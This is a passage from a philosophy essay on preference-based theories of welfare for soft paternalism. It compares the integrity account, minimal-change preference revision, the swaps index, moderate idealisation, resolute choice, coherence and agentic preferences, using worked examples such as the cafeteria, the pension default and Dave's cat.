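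Weights would solve the problem directly. Suppose the preference about clothes has a weight of 1, and when we split it, the weights of the six new preferences must add up to 1. Fashion then has a total weight of 2 however finely we divide it, and the helmet still wins by five to two. But we need a reason to give clothes the same weight as sunscreen. We could weight each preference by what she spends on it, but coats cost more than sunscreen whether or not she cares about them more. Weighting by how often she acts on a preference has a similar drawback, since she gets dressed every day and sees the dentist twice a year. The natural choice is to weight each preference by how much it matters to her. We would then use the links to identify which of her concerns bear on the helmet, but the weights would determine which side wins.

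Alternatively, we could accept a verdict only if every reasonable way of dividing up the preferences on both sides supports it. Like Bernheim and Rangel's rule, this would be cautious. It would leave some conflicts unresolved, including the cyclist's, but would still settle the easier ones. If only a passing impulse supports the diner's preference for pudding, and her preference for going without is part of a long effort to stay healthy, no reasonable way of counting will make the preference for pudding the more integrated one.

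### Attachments with few links

Even a perfect rule for counting links would not show that their number is a good guide to importance. Imagine a man who is devoted to his brother and visits him every Sunday, though the devotion affects little else in his week. He also likes punctuality, which affects which trains he takes, when he eats, whom he employs and how he feels about nearly everyone he meets. Punctuality is far more central by the count, but he would give it up without hesitation if he had to stop caring about one of the two.

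A web made of types and tokens may be especially bad at representing love, since the man does not love his brother as an instance of some general preference for brothers. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper explains a related point Williams made about morality, that someone who responds to a person he loves because it accords with a moral principle has had "one thought too many". Similarly, we may misunderstand the man's devotion if we look for a general preference that supports it. His devotion may have no such support and be just as strong, which is why Williams could count involvement with a single person as a ground project.

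The best reply is that love is usually linked to many more preferences than we notice. Most of what a mother wants is not about her child. But if she stopped caring about him, she might also stop wanting her job, her house, her savings and her early nights, and she might no longer mind how people drive past the school. Many of these links show only when something goes wrong. The man who visits his brother on Sundays might sell his house if his brother fell ill. So to measure how central a preference is, we should imagine removing it and see how much the person's other preferences would change, in emergencies as well as in an ordinary week. We used the same test to decide whether a link was real, and by that test punctuality may support much less than it seemed to.

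This reply is convincing for parents and brothers but less so for a solitary passion. Suppose a retired clerk climbs a hill on every clear night to look at Saturn. He has never read a book on astronomy or joined a club, and he has told nobody about it. If he lost interest in Saturn, he would stay at home in the evenings and everything else he wants would remain the same, yet he would give up his pension before he gave up these climbs.

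The sacrifices the clerk would make for his love of Saturn show how strongly he cares about it, not how integrated that preference is. His preference for a pension neither supports his love of Saturn nor depends on it, so his willingness to give up one for the other does not link them. A defender of the account can either measure links alone and accept that the clerk's passion counts as peripheral, or follow Noggle and let a preference be central partly because of how much it matters to the person.

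The second option seems better to anyone who came to preferentialism through the internalist intuition, since it would be strange to measure a man's welfare by what he can care about and then disregard what he cares about most. Its drawback is that Grüne-Yanoff relied on links so that nobody could make a preference central just by saying it was. But we can judge how much something matters to the clerk by what he does for it on cold nights, without relying on what he says.

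The mistake would also do less harm than it might seem, because the integrity account removes preferences only where they contradict each other. As long as the clerk consistently prefers the hill to his armchair, his love of Saturn counts towards his welfare, however few links it has. It is at risk only if he sometimes prefers the armchair, for example when someone has lit the fire, and his liking for comfort is linked to much else that he wants.

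## Restoring consistency by removing the least integrated preferences

Once we know which of two contradictory preferences is better integrated, it seems natural to keep that one and disregard the other. Grüne-Yanoff builds this idea into a procedure for measuring welfare, with five steps:

1. List the person's preferences, including the general ones behind her choices.
2. Score each preference for centrality.
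3. List the ways of making the set consistent by removing preferences.
4. Rank these revisions by cost, which is the total centrality of the preferences they remove, and choose the cheapest.
5. If the remaining preferences don't cover a comparison that matters for policy, derive the missing preference from a more central one.

If no core preference bears on the matter, a soft paternalist has no grounds for intervening and should leave things alone.

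Suppose the diner's preference for going without pudding scores 6 for integration, because it belongs to a long effort to stay fit, and her preference for eating it scores 1. Removing the preference for eating pudding loses 1 point and removing the other loses 6, so we remove the first and count her as better off without the pudding. If the cafeteria then adds a lentil soup, which she has never compared with pudding, we can derive a preference for the soup from her wish to stay fit.

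The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes incomplete preferences that can be completed in exactly one way, in several ways, or not at all. If fitness is the only core concern that bears on lunch, the diner's preferences can be completed in one way. If she also cares deeply about her grandmother's recipes, and the pudding is one of them, they can be completed in two. Someone who can't say whether she would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda may lack a more central preference that would settle the question.

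### Finding the cheapest removal

Picture each option as a point and each preference x ≻ y as an arrow from x to y. The preferences are consistent if nobody can follow the arrows and get back to where he started. A direct contradiction is a loop of two arrows, and the stamp collector's preferences form a loop of three. If c(p) is the centrality of preference p, we want the set R of preferences that minimises

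cost(R) = Σ c(p), summed over every p in R,

among all the sets whose removal leaves no loop.

Computer scientists call this the weighted feedback arc set problem. No known exact method is fast for every large set of options. For small sets, we can try every ranking and add up the centrality of the preferences it contradicts. Three options have 6 rankings, and ten have about 3.6 million, which a computer can check quickly. The 23-item lunch menu mentioned in *Preference change and conservatism* (Grüne-Yanoff 2011) has about 2.6 × 10²², too many to try one at a time. But a program that builds the ranking from the top down has to consider only the sets of items that might fill the top places, of which there are about 8.4 million. Finding good centrality scores is a much bigger obstacle than the computing.

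Give the collector's three preferences the scores 5, 3 and 1.

| Preference removed | Cost | Ranking that remains |
|---|---|---|
| A ≻ B | 5 | B ≻ C ≻ A |
| B ≻ C | 3 | C ≻ A ≻ B |
| C ≻ A | 1 | A ≻ B ≻ C |

The revision that gives up the least integration removes her preference for C over A and puts A first, which breaks the tie between the three rankings. Scores of 100, 99 and 98 would give the same result, because only their order matters here. Their sizes also matter when several loops share a preference.

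Ties can still occur when many preferences are equally central. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a "self-torturer" who wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up by one setting, which he can hardly feel, in return for $10,000, and he can never turn it down. He prefers each setting to the one before, but at high settings he would gladly give back his fortune to return to 0. Suppose he prefers 0 to every setting above 600, and that avoiding agony is far more central to him than any single payment. The least disruptive revision then removes just one of his preferences for going up a step, which could be any of the first 601, and the setting just below that step then ranks highest. So the procedure correctly implies that he should stop somewhere, but the stopping point could be any setting from 0 to 600.

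### When peripheral preferences outvote a central one

Adding up the centralities of the removed preferences can have a worse result. The following example is invented to test this method and does not come from Grüne-Yanoff. A woman prefers teaching (A) to banking (B), and this preference has a centrality of 5 because it reflects what she thinks work is for. She also prefers banking to law (C), accountancy (D) and the civil service (E), and prefers each of these three to teaching. These six preferences have a centrality of 2 each.

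Her preferences contain three loops, one through each of the other jobs, and all three include her preference for teaching over banking. Removing that preference breaks every loop, for a loss of 5. If we keep it, we have to remove another preference from each loop, for a total loss of 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. The revision with the smallest loss therefore removes her most central preference. It also ranks banking first and teaching last, the opposite of what that preference would suggest.

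This result depends on the number of other jobs. Without the civil service there would be only two loops, and keeping her preference for teaching over banking would cost 4, so teaching would rank above banking. It seems odd that a third job, which she may not be considering, could make banking better for her than teaching.

The fact that six preferences outnumber one is a weak defense of the sum, because the six together give little reason to choose banking over teaching. If they all rest on pay, because banking pays best and teaching worst, then the sum counts a single modest concern six times. If they rest on different things, she might prefer banking to law because of the commute and law to teaching because of the colleagues. It doesn't follow that banking has a better commute or better colleagues than teaching. And if the choice is only between teaching and banking, neither job satisfies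 her preference for banking over law, so it is hard to see why that preference should count against teaching.

An alternative rule is to protect the most central preferences first. We compare revisions by the most central preference each would remove, and choose the revision for which this preference is least central. We add up the scores of the removed preferences only to break ties. Under this rule the woman keeps her preference for teaching over banking, since the most central preference she loses has a score of 2 rather than 5. However, she can break each of the three loops in two ways, which gives eight revisions with the same total score of 6. Teaching is the best job in only one of them. The rule therefore excludes banking as her best job but doesn't determine which of the other jobs is best.

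Protecting the core first also makes the result depend heavily on small differences in score. We would give up ten preferences with a score of 4.9 to save one with a score of 5, although the scores are too rough to justify this. A reasonable compromise is to divide preferences into a few broad layers, as Noggle does, and protect each layer from the ones outside it. Within a layer, we would add up the losses, counting preferences that rest on the same concern as one. This would give the right answer in the teacher's case if her view of what work is for belongs to the core and her other concerns do not. We would still have to decide where the core ends.

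### Earlier models of preference change

The idea of restoring consistency with as little change as possible comes from the theory of belief revision, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson developed in the 1980s. On this theory, someone who learns a fact that contradicts her beliefs should accept it and give up no more of her old beliefs than she has to. Gärdenfors showed that anyone who follows certain axioms when revising her beliefs acts as if she had ranked them by "epistemic entrenchment" and gave up the least entrenched first. The axioms do not determine the ranking, so a stubborn prejudice can rank highest. The integrity account is meant to fill this gap for preferences by ranking them according to the links between them.

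Hansson (1995), in *Changes in Preference*, applied a similar framework to preferences and distinguished four kinds of change. A person can acquire a preference (revision) or lose one (contraction), and an alternative can be added to the set she is comparing or removed from it. The integrity account relies on contraction, and the lentil soup is an example of an added alternative.

Hansson's revision treats the new preference as fixed. Grüne-Yanoff illustrates this with a woman who prefers an Afghan restaurant to a Bangladeshi one and the Bangladeshi one to a Chinese one. After trying the menus again, she comes to prefer the Chinese restaurant to the Afghan one. Three rankings fit her new preference:

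- Bangladeshi ≻ Chinese ≻ Afghan, which reverses two of her original comparisons.
- Chinese ≻ Afghan ≻ Bangladeshi, which also reverses two.
- Chinese ≻ Bangladeshi ≻ Afghan, which reverses all three.

Hansson's model rules out the last of these because it changes more than it needs to, but the other two tie. On the integrity account, we could break the tie by comparing how central her two old preferences are. We could instead disregard the new preference, if it reflects one good dumpling and the old ones reflect years of happy evenings. That option matters for policy, because a preference someone has just formed during a sales pitch shouldn't override older ones merely because it is new.

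Grüne-Yanoff adds a qualification that applies to any kind of minimal change. If the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants have similar food, whatever led the woman to prefer the Chinese restaurant to the Afghan one may also be a reason to prefer it to the Bangladeshi one. The ranking that reverses everything would then make the most sense. Similarly, two preferences that rest on the same reason should often be kept or removed together, even if removing only one would restore consistency.

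Another of his cases shows why we should list only the preferences a person actually has. Suppose the woman comes to prefer Chinese to Bangladeshi, and later Bangladeshi to Afghan. If she has never compared Chinese with Afghan, her new preferences are consistent. But if an economist had earlier added a preference for Afghan over Chinese because her old preferences implied it, he would now find a loop and remove one of her actual preferences.

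Alechina, Liu and Logan, in *Efficient minimal preference change*, measure change by the number of preferences removed, counting each one equally. In their example, Alice ranks apples first, then pears, oranges and bananas. She learns that bananas are much healthier than apples and comes to prefer them. She therefore has to give up her preference for apples over bananas, along with two others, because otherwise the old preference would still follow from the rest. The other two can be her preferences for pears and oranges over bananas, or those for apples over pears and oranges. Each revision removes three preferences, so the count cannot decide between them, though centrality scores could.

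Alechina and colleagues also show why we should deal with several conflicts together. Suppose someone prefers x to y, y to z, and x to z, and we want to remove her preferences for x over z and for x over y. If we start with x over z, we must also break the chain that leads from x to z through y, which we might do by removing y over z. Removing x over y then brings the total to three. Two removals would have been enough, because removing x over y also breaks the chain. Alechina and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set of removals is hard in general when we want to remove several preferences, but quick when we want to remove only one.

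Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, solve a closely related problem using choices alone. For each ranking P, they look at every choice a that a person makes from a menu M and count the options on the menu that P places above a. They call the lowest average count that any ranking achieves the swaps index:

I = min over P of Σ f(M, a) × (number of options in M that P ranks above a)

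Here f(M, a) is the share of her observed choices in which she faces menu M and takes a. They propose measuring her welfare by the ranking that achieves this minimum. When every menu has two options, the calculation is the same as finding the preferences with the smallest total weight whose removal restores consistency, except that the weights are frequencies instead of centrality scores. If a collector takes A over B five times, B over C three times and C over A once, the ranking is again A ≻ B ≻ C, and the index is 1/9.

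The swaps index can also favour an indirect comparison over a direct one. Suppose a person takes x from the pair x and y in 45 per cent of her choices, and y from the pair y and z in another 45 per cent. In 5 per cent she takes z from the pair x and z, and in the last 5 per cent she takes y when all three are available. The best ranking by the index is x ≻ y ≻ z, with a value of 0.10. Bernheim and Rangel's rule would rank z above x, because she never takes x when z is available.

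Apesteguia and Ballester defend this result well by showing that, in many models where a person has a true ranking and sometimes makes mistakes, their method recovers the true ranking. In these models, her frequent choices of x over y and y over z are good evidence that she prefers x to z. Similarly, if the teacher had a hidden ranking of jobs and each of her six peripheral preferences roughly indicated it, those preferences would be evidence for banking. But the integrity account does not assume that people have a hidden ranking, so it can't use this defence for adding up preferences.

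### How each removal changes the other scores

The procedure scores all the preferences before it removes any, although centrality depends on what else is in the web. Suppose a woman has contradictory preferences about where to live and how to travel to work, and her preferences have the following links:

- Cycling has 4 links: a flat in town, a route along the canal, fitness and saving money.
- Driving has 3: a house in the suburbs, a garage and weekend trips.
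- The house has 5: driving, the garage, a garden, quiet and a dog.
- The flat has 4: cycling, the canal route, the theatre and friends nearby.

She wants the garage only for a car, and she can use the canal route only if she lives in the flat.

If we settle travel first, we remove her preference for driving because it has fewer links than cycling, and we remove her preference for a garage with it. The house then has only 3 links, fewer than the flat, so we remove her preference for the house too. If we settle housing first, we remove her preferences for the flat and the canal route. Cycling then has only 2 links, fewer than driving, so we remove her preference for cycling. The order alone therefore determines whether we count her as better off cycling from a flat or driving from a suburban house.

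Keeping the original scores avoids this problem but creates another. We would remove driving and the flat, which have a combined score of 7, and conclude that she should live in the suburbs and cycle to work. That would preserve only 5 of the links listed above, whereas cycling from the flat or driving from the house would each preserve 7. Removing the least integrated preference in each conflict would therefore leave a less integrated set than we could have had.

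We could instead compare complete sets of surviving preferences and choose the set with the most links. This fits the idea of integrity better, and the result doesn't depend on the order in which we resolve the conflicts. The two coherent lives tie in this example, but that seems fair for someone who could be happy in either. The drawback is that the most integrated consistent life could be far from what she wants today. For a single isolated conflict, such as fruit versus cake, the two approaches usually agree.

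### What follows for the cafeteria, the pension and the doorstep sale

The cafeteria director has to serve people whose webs differ. Suppose the order of the dishes affects what 100 of her customers take. For 40 of them, fruit is linked to a core concern for health, and only a passing impulse supports cake. For another 15, who bake at home and plan their weekends around it, cake is better integrated. For the remaining 45, neither dish is linked to much else. The account favours putting fruit first for the 40 and cake first for the 15.

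The advice not to intervene when no core preference is at stake is hard to apply to the 45 customers, because the director has to put the dishes in some order. She can, however, disregard these customers when she chooses the order, because on this account neither order is better for them. If all 100 customers were like this, she could choose whichever order was most convenient, but she couldn't claim to be improving anyone's welfare. It is less clear how she should weigh the 40 against the 15, because centrality scores compare preferences within one person's web, and a score of 6 for one customer doesn't mean the same as a score of 6 for another.

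With pensions, the main difficulty may be that an employee has no settled preference about saving. If she wants to keep her home and not depend on her children in old age, and both wishes are central, the fifth step lets us derive a preference for saving from them. That preference supports automatic enrolment, but it could count against a rate as low as the 3 per cent default that Madrian and Shea studied, because she may need to save much more than that for a secure old age.

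For some employees, the derivation leads to the opposite conclusion. A man paying for his mother's care, or with high-interest debts, may have a core preference for keeping the money now. A default he can easily leave will do him little harm if he notices it, but the same inertia that keeps others enrolled could keep him enrolled. If the company knows many of its employees are in his position, it might do better to ask everyone to choose.

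The account is most helpful in the case of the doorstep sale, because it gives a reason for one preference to prevail. The buyer's preference two days later should count for more than his preference in front of the seller if the later one is better integrated. A man who agrees to buy a $900 vacuum cleaner may have been saving to visit his daughter, and almost nothing else he wants may depend on a better vacuum cleaner. But sometimes the earlier preference is better integrated. A woman who has wanted a piano since childhood might buy one from a persuasive salesman and then lose her nerve. Cancelling would be a mistake for her, even though her later preference is calmer.

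The man who bought the vacuum cleaner may have said yes because he wishes to please people. That wish could be very central to him, and may also affect his work, his friendships and his marriage. But it supports agreeing with the salesman, not owning a vacuum cleaner, so it gives him little reason to keep the machine once the salesman has gone. To apply the account, we have to be careful about whether he preferred to agree or to own the machine.

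Cooling-off rules also require less knowledge than the other policies, because nobody has to score a buyer's preferences before he decides. The director has to guess what her customers care about, while a law that allows cancellation lets each buyer act on what he knows about himself. But the law will not help people who never get round to cancelling, and it gives the woman with the piano a chance to make a mistake.

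### Why the surviving preferences should count

A procedure can produce a consistent ranking without measuring anyone's welfare. For example, ranking the stamps alphabetically would also remove the loop in the collector's preferences. Supporters of the integrity account therefore need to explain why satisfying the better integrated preferences makes a person better off. They can appeal to the value of integrity, to promoting what she cares about most, and to stability.

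It is hard to defend the account by claiming that integrity is itself good for a person, even though many people admire those who live by their deepest commitments. If integrity is good for people whether or not they care about it, we have added an item to an objective list and given up the internalist intuition, but if it is good only for those who care about it, the account no longer applies to people who enjoy being changeable. Making a person's list of preferences consistent also does not necessarily make the person integrated. The economist removes the diner's preference for pudding from his calculations, but she still has the craving and may feel as divided as before.

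A more promising argument is that central preferences matter because so much else that a person wants depends on them. If the diner loses her health, she also loses her running, her travels and perhaps her time with her grandchildren. So a preferentialist who wants her to get as much as possible of what she prefers has good reason to protect her health. This argument relies only on her own preferences and doesn't require her to value integrity.

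This argument supports protecting the core only when the core is at stake, and the centrality scores don't measure whether it is. Suppose the diner's health matters ten times as much to her as all the puddings she will ever eat. Today's pudding might provide a thousandth of her lifetime's enjoyment of pudding and reduce her health by only a hundred-thousandth. On a scale where all her puddings are worth 1 and her health is worth 10, she would gain 0.001 by eating it and lose 0.0001. She should eat it, even though her preference not to is part of a much more central concern.

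A defender can reply that the director is influencing a habit, not a single lunch. This is a fair point if the harm builds up. If each pudding in a long daily habit removed a five-thousandth of her health, the loss would be 0.002 each time, and going without would be better. But to know which figure applies, we need facts about how puddings affect health as well as what she wants. A better measure of revision cost would multiply the centrality of a concern by how much the choice affects it. This measure would still favour the core in most serious conflicts, but a core concern would no longer determine every trivial choice that affects it.

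Stability is a different kind of reason to rely on a preference. A young employee's contributions will pay for her life decades from now, so it seems sensible to rely on preferences she will still have then. Grüne-Yanoff defends a related principle of conservatism, under which a person may keep a preference unless she has good reason to give it up. Changing preferences takes effort, especially when they involve appetite or addiction. Old preferences can preserve the results of reasoning she has forgotten. And frequent changes would disrupt her plans and her sense of who she is.

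These are good reasons for a person not to change her own preferences unnecessarily, but not all of them apply to an economist measuring her welfare. He can disregard her craving for cigarettes without the effort it would take her to lose it. A peripheral preference, such as an aversion to a restaurant that once made her ill, may rest on forgotten reasoning as easily as a central one. The point about plans does apply, because an economist who followed her passing moods would keep changing his answer about whether her pension was good for her.

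The most central preferences are also not always the most stable. A man may want a cigarette every day for forty years, while his commitment to his marriage, which he had built everything else around, may end within months in a divorce. To predict what he will prefer when he is old, we would learn more from evidence about how long each kind of preference usually lasts than from a count of its links.

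## Accounts that correct errors but keep core commitments

The integrity account has to allow some information. The diner's wish to stay fit counts against pudding only if pudding is bad for her fitness, and she can't learn that from her preferences. Grüne-Yanoff allows facts that help us derive one preference from another or make a person's preferences more consistent, so he calls the integrity account a "sub-case" of the full-information account.

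It is fair to call the integrity account a sub-case of the full-information account when describing the procedure, since both ask what someone would prefer after learning certain facts, and the integrity account uses a shorter list. But the label suggests that the two accounts will agree, and they may not. What a person would prefer after learning some of the facts may differ from what she would prefer after learning them all. For example, a passenger who hears about only one of two delays may switch to a slower bus that she would have avoided had she known about both.

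The accounts can rank the same options differently, as with the taxpayer who spends her Saturdays at a dance club. Her fully informed self, who knows what concerts are like for a trained listener, may prefer concerts to dancing. If nothing she wants now depends on that knowledge, the integrity account excludes it and ranks dancing first. In the diner's case, where the disagreement isn't about facts, the full-information account may leave her craving for pudding in place, while the integrity account removes it.

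The accounts therefore differ in which facts they admit and in how they settle the conflicts that remain. We could combine them by correcting a person's beliefs and then removing her least integrated preferences, but the order matters. Suppose a woman wrongly believes that she has coeliac disease. Her preference for avoiding bread supports five others, such as keeping a separate toaster and turning down dinner invitations. Her preference for eating the bread her father bakes supports three, including visiting him on Sundays. If we count the supported preferences first, we keep her preference for avoiding bread. If we first tell her that the diagnosis was wrong, she no longer has a reason to avoid bread or to hold the five preferences that depend on avoiding it, so we keep her preference for her father's bread. Counting first would preserve a preference based on a mistake because many of her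 other preferences rest on the same mistake.

### Correcting the edge of the web

Noggle's own proposal, moderate idealisation, is also based on what someone would want if we corrected her peripheral beliefs and desires but left her central ones intact. We may inform her as fully as we like, provided she keeps the concerns and convictions that make her who she is. Noggle says this preserves her integrity.

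This gives Noggle an answer to Enoch, who asked why anyone who bases welfare on desires would correct them. Noggle corrects a person's peripheral desires so that they serve her core desires better, not because he thinks informed desires detect some value outside her. Suppose a woman wants to be a loyal friend but stays away from her friend in hospital because she wrongly thinks he wants to be alone. Once we correct her belief, she wants to visit him, and visiting him does more for the loyalty she cares about. Her peripheral desires can be wrong because her core desires set a standard for them. This argument gives us no reason to correct her core desires, which have no such standard.

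Leaving a person's core commitments alone also makes it easier to say what she would want. Noggle compares predicting what he would want after a radical conversion to predicting what he would want after a lobotomy, which depends on which parts of him remain. He also makes a Kantian moral argument that if persons are ends in themselves, and their own ends partly make them who they are, then respecting them means giving those ends special weight. This argument supports deferring to people better than it supports a theory of welfare, because we can respect a man's vow of poverty and still doubt that poverty is good for him.

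The core contains beliefs as well as desires, which raises a harder problem. Noggle includes religious and political convictions, and sometimes scientific ones. A man might have organised his life around the belief that prayer alone cures illness, and so refuse antibiotics that would cure his infection. Correcting this belief might change him as much as losing his faith would. With full information he would probably want the antibiotics, but moderate idealisation seems to leave his refusal in place.

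Noggle could reply that the man's wish to live is also part of his core, and that a smaller correction may be enough. If the man learned how many people die of this infection when they only pray, he might decide that God works through doctors. But if only losing his faith would change his mind, Noggle can't recommend the antibiotics on the ground that they serve who the man is now.

Noggle admits that no sharp line divides the core from the periphery, and he thinks changes can preserve a person's integrity to different degrees. As we imagine larger changes closer to the core, the question of what would be good for her gradually becomes the question of what kind of person to be. He compares this to the difference between choosing a move in chess and choosing whether to play chess or draughts. A good move in draughts is irrelevant to someone deciding where to put her bishop, but she can't use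 the aims of chess to decide which game to play. Similarly, someone choosing between life as an underpaid social worker and life as a rich drug dealer may choose the life with less welfare because it is morally better.

Randy, an example Noggle takes from Rosati, falls between these two questions. He has memorised Ayn Rand's *The Virtue of Selfishness* and lives by its principles, but he is lonely, and his family finds him rude and dogmatic. If he values friendship as deeply as his principles, he may have to give up one or the other. Noggle thinks he can rely on the rest of his core to decide which. This is sensible advice for Randy, but it is less useful to an economist who wants to measure his welfare before he has decided.

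### Keeping to a plan

Many core commitments are commitments to doing something repeatedly, so a single choice may be weak evidence of whether someone is living by them. DesRoches, in *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics*, judges patterns of choice instead. The example is Joe, the man who takes cake or fruit depending on which is more prominent, who is now also assumed to have a "value commitment" to his health. Joe regards his health as giving him reasons to act, feels positively about it, and continues to value it in different settings and when he reflects. Because of this commitment, he adopts a plan for what to eat, and when he carries it out, his choices express what DesRoches calls values-based preferences.

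Joe could respond to temptation in three ways. If he is myopic, he drops the plan when the cake looks good. If he is sophisticated, he foresees this and takes precautions, such as drinking a litre of water before lunch to reduce his craving. If he is resolute, he keeps to the plan. DesRoches argues that he should be resolute, because he then gets the fruit without the discomfort of drinking the water. This is right if Joe can keep to a plan just by deciding to, but if he can't, the water may be his best option.

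Infante and colleagues object that it is arbitrary to trust the plan over the craving. They imagine Joe in front of a mirror, regretting the cake he wanted at the counter, and ask why we should trust his judgement at the mirror. DesRoches has a good answer, adapted from the philosopher David Gauthier. Suppose Joe has 100 lunches ahead of him. At the counter he prefers cake today and fruit on the other 99 days, and away from the counter he prefers fruit every day. But in both places he prefers 100 pieces of fruit to 100 slices of cake. If he always gives in, he ends up with the 100 slices of cake. We can therefore conclude that he would do better with the fruit without favouring his judgement at the mirror. Bernheim and Rangel's cautious rule would also rank the 100 pieces of fruit above the 100 slices of cake, if Joe chose between them as he says he would.

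Joe may still eat some cake. A healthy plan has room for a few unhealthy lunches, and he is free to reconsider his commitment altogether. He may also break the plan when a craving is strong enough. Gauthier's test for this is whether Joe, at the moment of temptation, would be willing to give in to every craving of the same strength.

Suppose each slice of cake reduces Joe's health by 5 units. On 90 ordinary days, a slice is worth 6 to him while he is looking at it and 3 when he thinks about it at any other time. On 10 festive days, those values are 11 and 8. On an ordinary day, he would reject a policy of eating cake on every ordinary day, because he would gain 1 that day but expects to lose 2 on each of the other 89. At a wedding, he would accept a policy of eating cake on every festive day, because he would gain 6 that day and expects to gain 3 on each of the other nine.

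This approach avoids a problem with the integrity account, which could rule out a single harmless pudding because health is so central. DesRoches corrects only choices that break Joe's plan without a strong enough reason, and lets Joe decide what he is committed to. But a cafeteria director can't easily tell whether today's cake is within his plan. The approach also applies only to people who have such a commitment. DesRoches treats satisfying values-based preferences as evidence that Joe is better off, but doesn't claim that his welfare consists in it. A preferentialist would need a further argument for that claim.

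### The nearest coherent version of a person

People without any settled plan can still have attitudes that don't fit together. Starting from this fact, one reply to the inner-rational-agent critique defines someone's purified preferences as those she would have if her attitudes met the requirements of rationality and otherwise stayed as close as possible to her actual ones. The requirements concern how her attitudes fit together, whatever process produced them, so we don't have to imagine a perfect reasoner inside her. For example, she might become coherent because a friend pointed out a contradiction.

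One such requirement comes from the philosopher John Broome. If a person intends to achieve something, and believes that doing so requires a certain action and that the action is up to her, she must intend that action. Suppose the diner intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires skipping pudding, and knows that the choice is hers, but intends to eat the pudding. We can make her coherent by replacing that last intention with an intention to skip it.

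However, she would be equally coherent if she ate the pudding and gave up her intention to stay healthy, which is also a single change. A defender of the coherence account can reply that giving up that intention would create new conflicts with her other intentions. This reply is good, but it resembles the integrity account's reason for protecting health, which is that so much else depends on it.

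If the two changes remain tied, the defender turns to outside evidence, such as the general truth that health is good for people. Hausman could accept this appeal, since he treats preferences only as evidence of welfare, but a preferentialist can't. The appeal also relies on someone else's view of health when the person's own attitudes don't settle the matter.

Counting changes can also sacrifice a person's deepest values. Suppose a woman has five attitudes, in two internally consistent groups of three and two that conflict with each other. The smallest change removes the group of two, even if those are her deepest values. A defender can reply that rationality usually requires a choice between attitudes of the same kind, such as two intentions, so a deep value will rarely compete with a whim. But the diner's plans to eat pudding today and to stay healthy are both intentions, and far more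 of her life depends on her health. The coherence account therefore needs some measure of centrality to protect what matters most to her. Without one, it keeps as many of her attitudes as possible, and the requirements of rationality determine which ones it drops.

### Preferences that people learn by trying things

Fabian and Dold (2022), in *Agentic preferences*, look at how a person came to have her preferences. They worry that a nudge may create the preference that policymakers then cite to justify the nudge. Asking people afterwards whether they approve doesn't solve this problem, because the nudge may have produced their approval too. Fabian and Dold therefore look for what they call agentic preferences, which are preferences that people have tested through experience.

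In Fabian and Dold's account, people test their preferences by acting on an idea of who they would like to be, noticing how they feel and how others respond, and adjusting. For example, a man who hopes to become an astronaut joins a gymnastics club and takes a course in astrochemistry. He loves the course but keeps skipping gymnastics. If this depresses him, he may really want to be an astronaut and should perhaps try swimming instead. If it doesn't bother him, a career in research may suit him better. The account is based partly on self-discrepancy theory, according to which people tend to feel depressed when they fall short of who they would like to be and anxious when they fall short of who they think they ought to be.

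Fabian and Dold give seven signs of an agentic preference. The person has learned it through choice and feedback, it serves a larger goal, and it fits into a coherent identity. Satisfying it feels about as good as she expected. She acts on it repeatedly, mostly without thinking, and with little need for willpower. Policymakers don't have to find all seven. A school-leaver's preference for a particular degree will show few of these signs, but her taste in music may show most of them.

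Her choices may also vary with the setting. Fabian and Dold mention a fitness influencer who keeps a strict diet but eats one slice of carrot cake a year, at his family's Thanksgiving. They see no mistake in this, because he cares about both his physique and his family and has found a time for each. They consider their account a psychologically richer version of values-based preferences. DesRoches asks whether Joe endorses his commitment on reflection, but Fabian and Dold also ask whether living by it has gone as he hoped.

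Some of the signs fit bad habits equally well. A man who has smoked for forty years lights up repeatedly, without thinking or needing willpower. Regret would count against his preference, but some smokers don't regret smoking. The approach is also least helpful for decisions that people make only once. An employee can't learn by trial how much to put into her pension, because she finds out how it feels to retire without savings only when it is too late to start saving.

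Because people correct their own preferences in this process, Fabian and Dold give policymakers a modest role. They think nudgers should let a person resolve conflicts among her agentic preferences herself. Grüne-Yanoff's procedure would instead let an economist resolve them by comparing how well integrated her preferences are.

### Three versions of Dave

Noggle's unhappy loner, Dave, would love having a cat but has never thought of getting one. Two variations on his case show further differences between the accounts. In the first, Dave knows that cats are good company and intends to find company, but whenever his neighbour offers him a kitten, he thinks of the litter tray and refuses. In the second, he has built his life around the ideal of needing nobody and would want a cat only if he gave up that ideal. The table shows whether each account favours the cat.

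| Account | Dave has never thought of a cat | He wants company but refuses the kitten | He has built his life around needing nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | yes | unclear, if he still refuses when fully informed | yes, if his informed self would want one |
| Integrity | yes, because he wants company | yes, if his wish for company is better integrated | no |
| Moderate idealisation | yes | yes, if his wish for company is part of his core | no |
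| Values-based preferences | only if he is committed to having company | only if he is committed to having company | no |
| Coherence | no verdict | yes, unless he gives up looking for company | no |
| Agentic preferences | not until he has tried living with one | not until he has resolved the conflict | unclear while solitude makes him unhappy |

The coherence account doesn't settle the original case because Dave's attitudes don't conflict. He wants company, but it has never occurred to him that a cat might provide it, so he isn't neglecting something he believes would work. Cathy, who wrongly thinks she is allergic to cats, is coherent too. To cover either case, a defender of the account would have to add a separate requirement that people know the relevant facts, and then work out what Dave and Cathy would want if they knew them.

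On Fabian and Dold's approach, Dave might borrow a cat for a month and see how he feels. This is reasonable advice about an animal that could live for fifteen years, though it may seem too cautious to a friend who is sure Dave would love a cat.

The accounts differ most over the Dave who has built his life around needing nobody. Fabian and Dold would treat his unhappiness as a sign that this ideal may not suit him, so even his core is open to correction. Noggle would say that Dave can ask whether to become a different kind of person, but that a cat wouldn't be good for him as he is. If Dave is unhappy because he secretly longs for company, this disagreement may disappear, since that longing could be part of his core too, as it may be for Randy. But if he has no such longing and would choose solitude again knowing exactly how it feels, we can say that the cat would be better for him only by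 judging his welfare by how he feels rather than by what he prefers.

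## How the accounts handle adapted, conflicted, changing and vague preferences

Dave may have arrived at his ideal of needing nobody by himself, but other people get their deepest commitments from an upbringing that mainly benefits somebody else. In 1973 the philosopher Thomas Hill described a wife who buys the clothes her husband likes, invites the guests he wants to see and moves to a new city for his job, as if her own friendships didn't matter. She forms few interests of her own and thinks they matter less than his. Nobody forces her to live this way. She agrees that women are as able as men, but she believes that a woman's proper role is to serve her family, and much of her happiness comes from thinking that she does it well.

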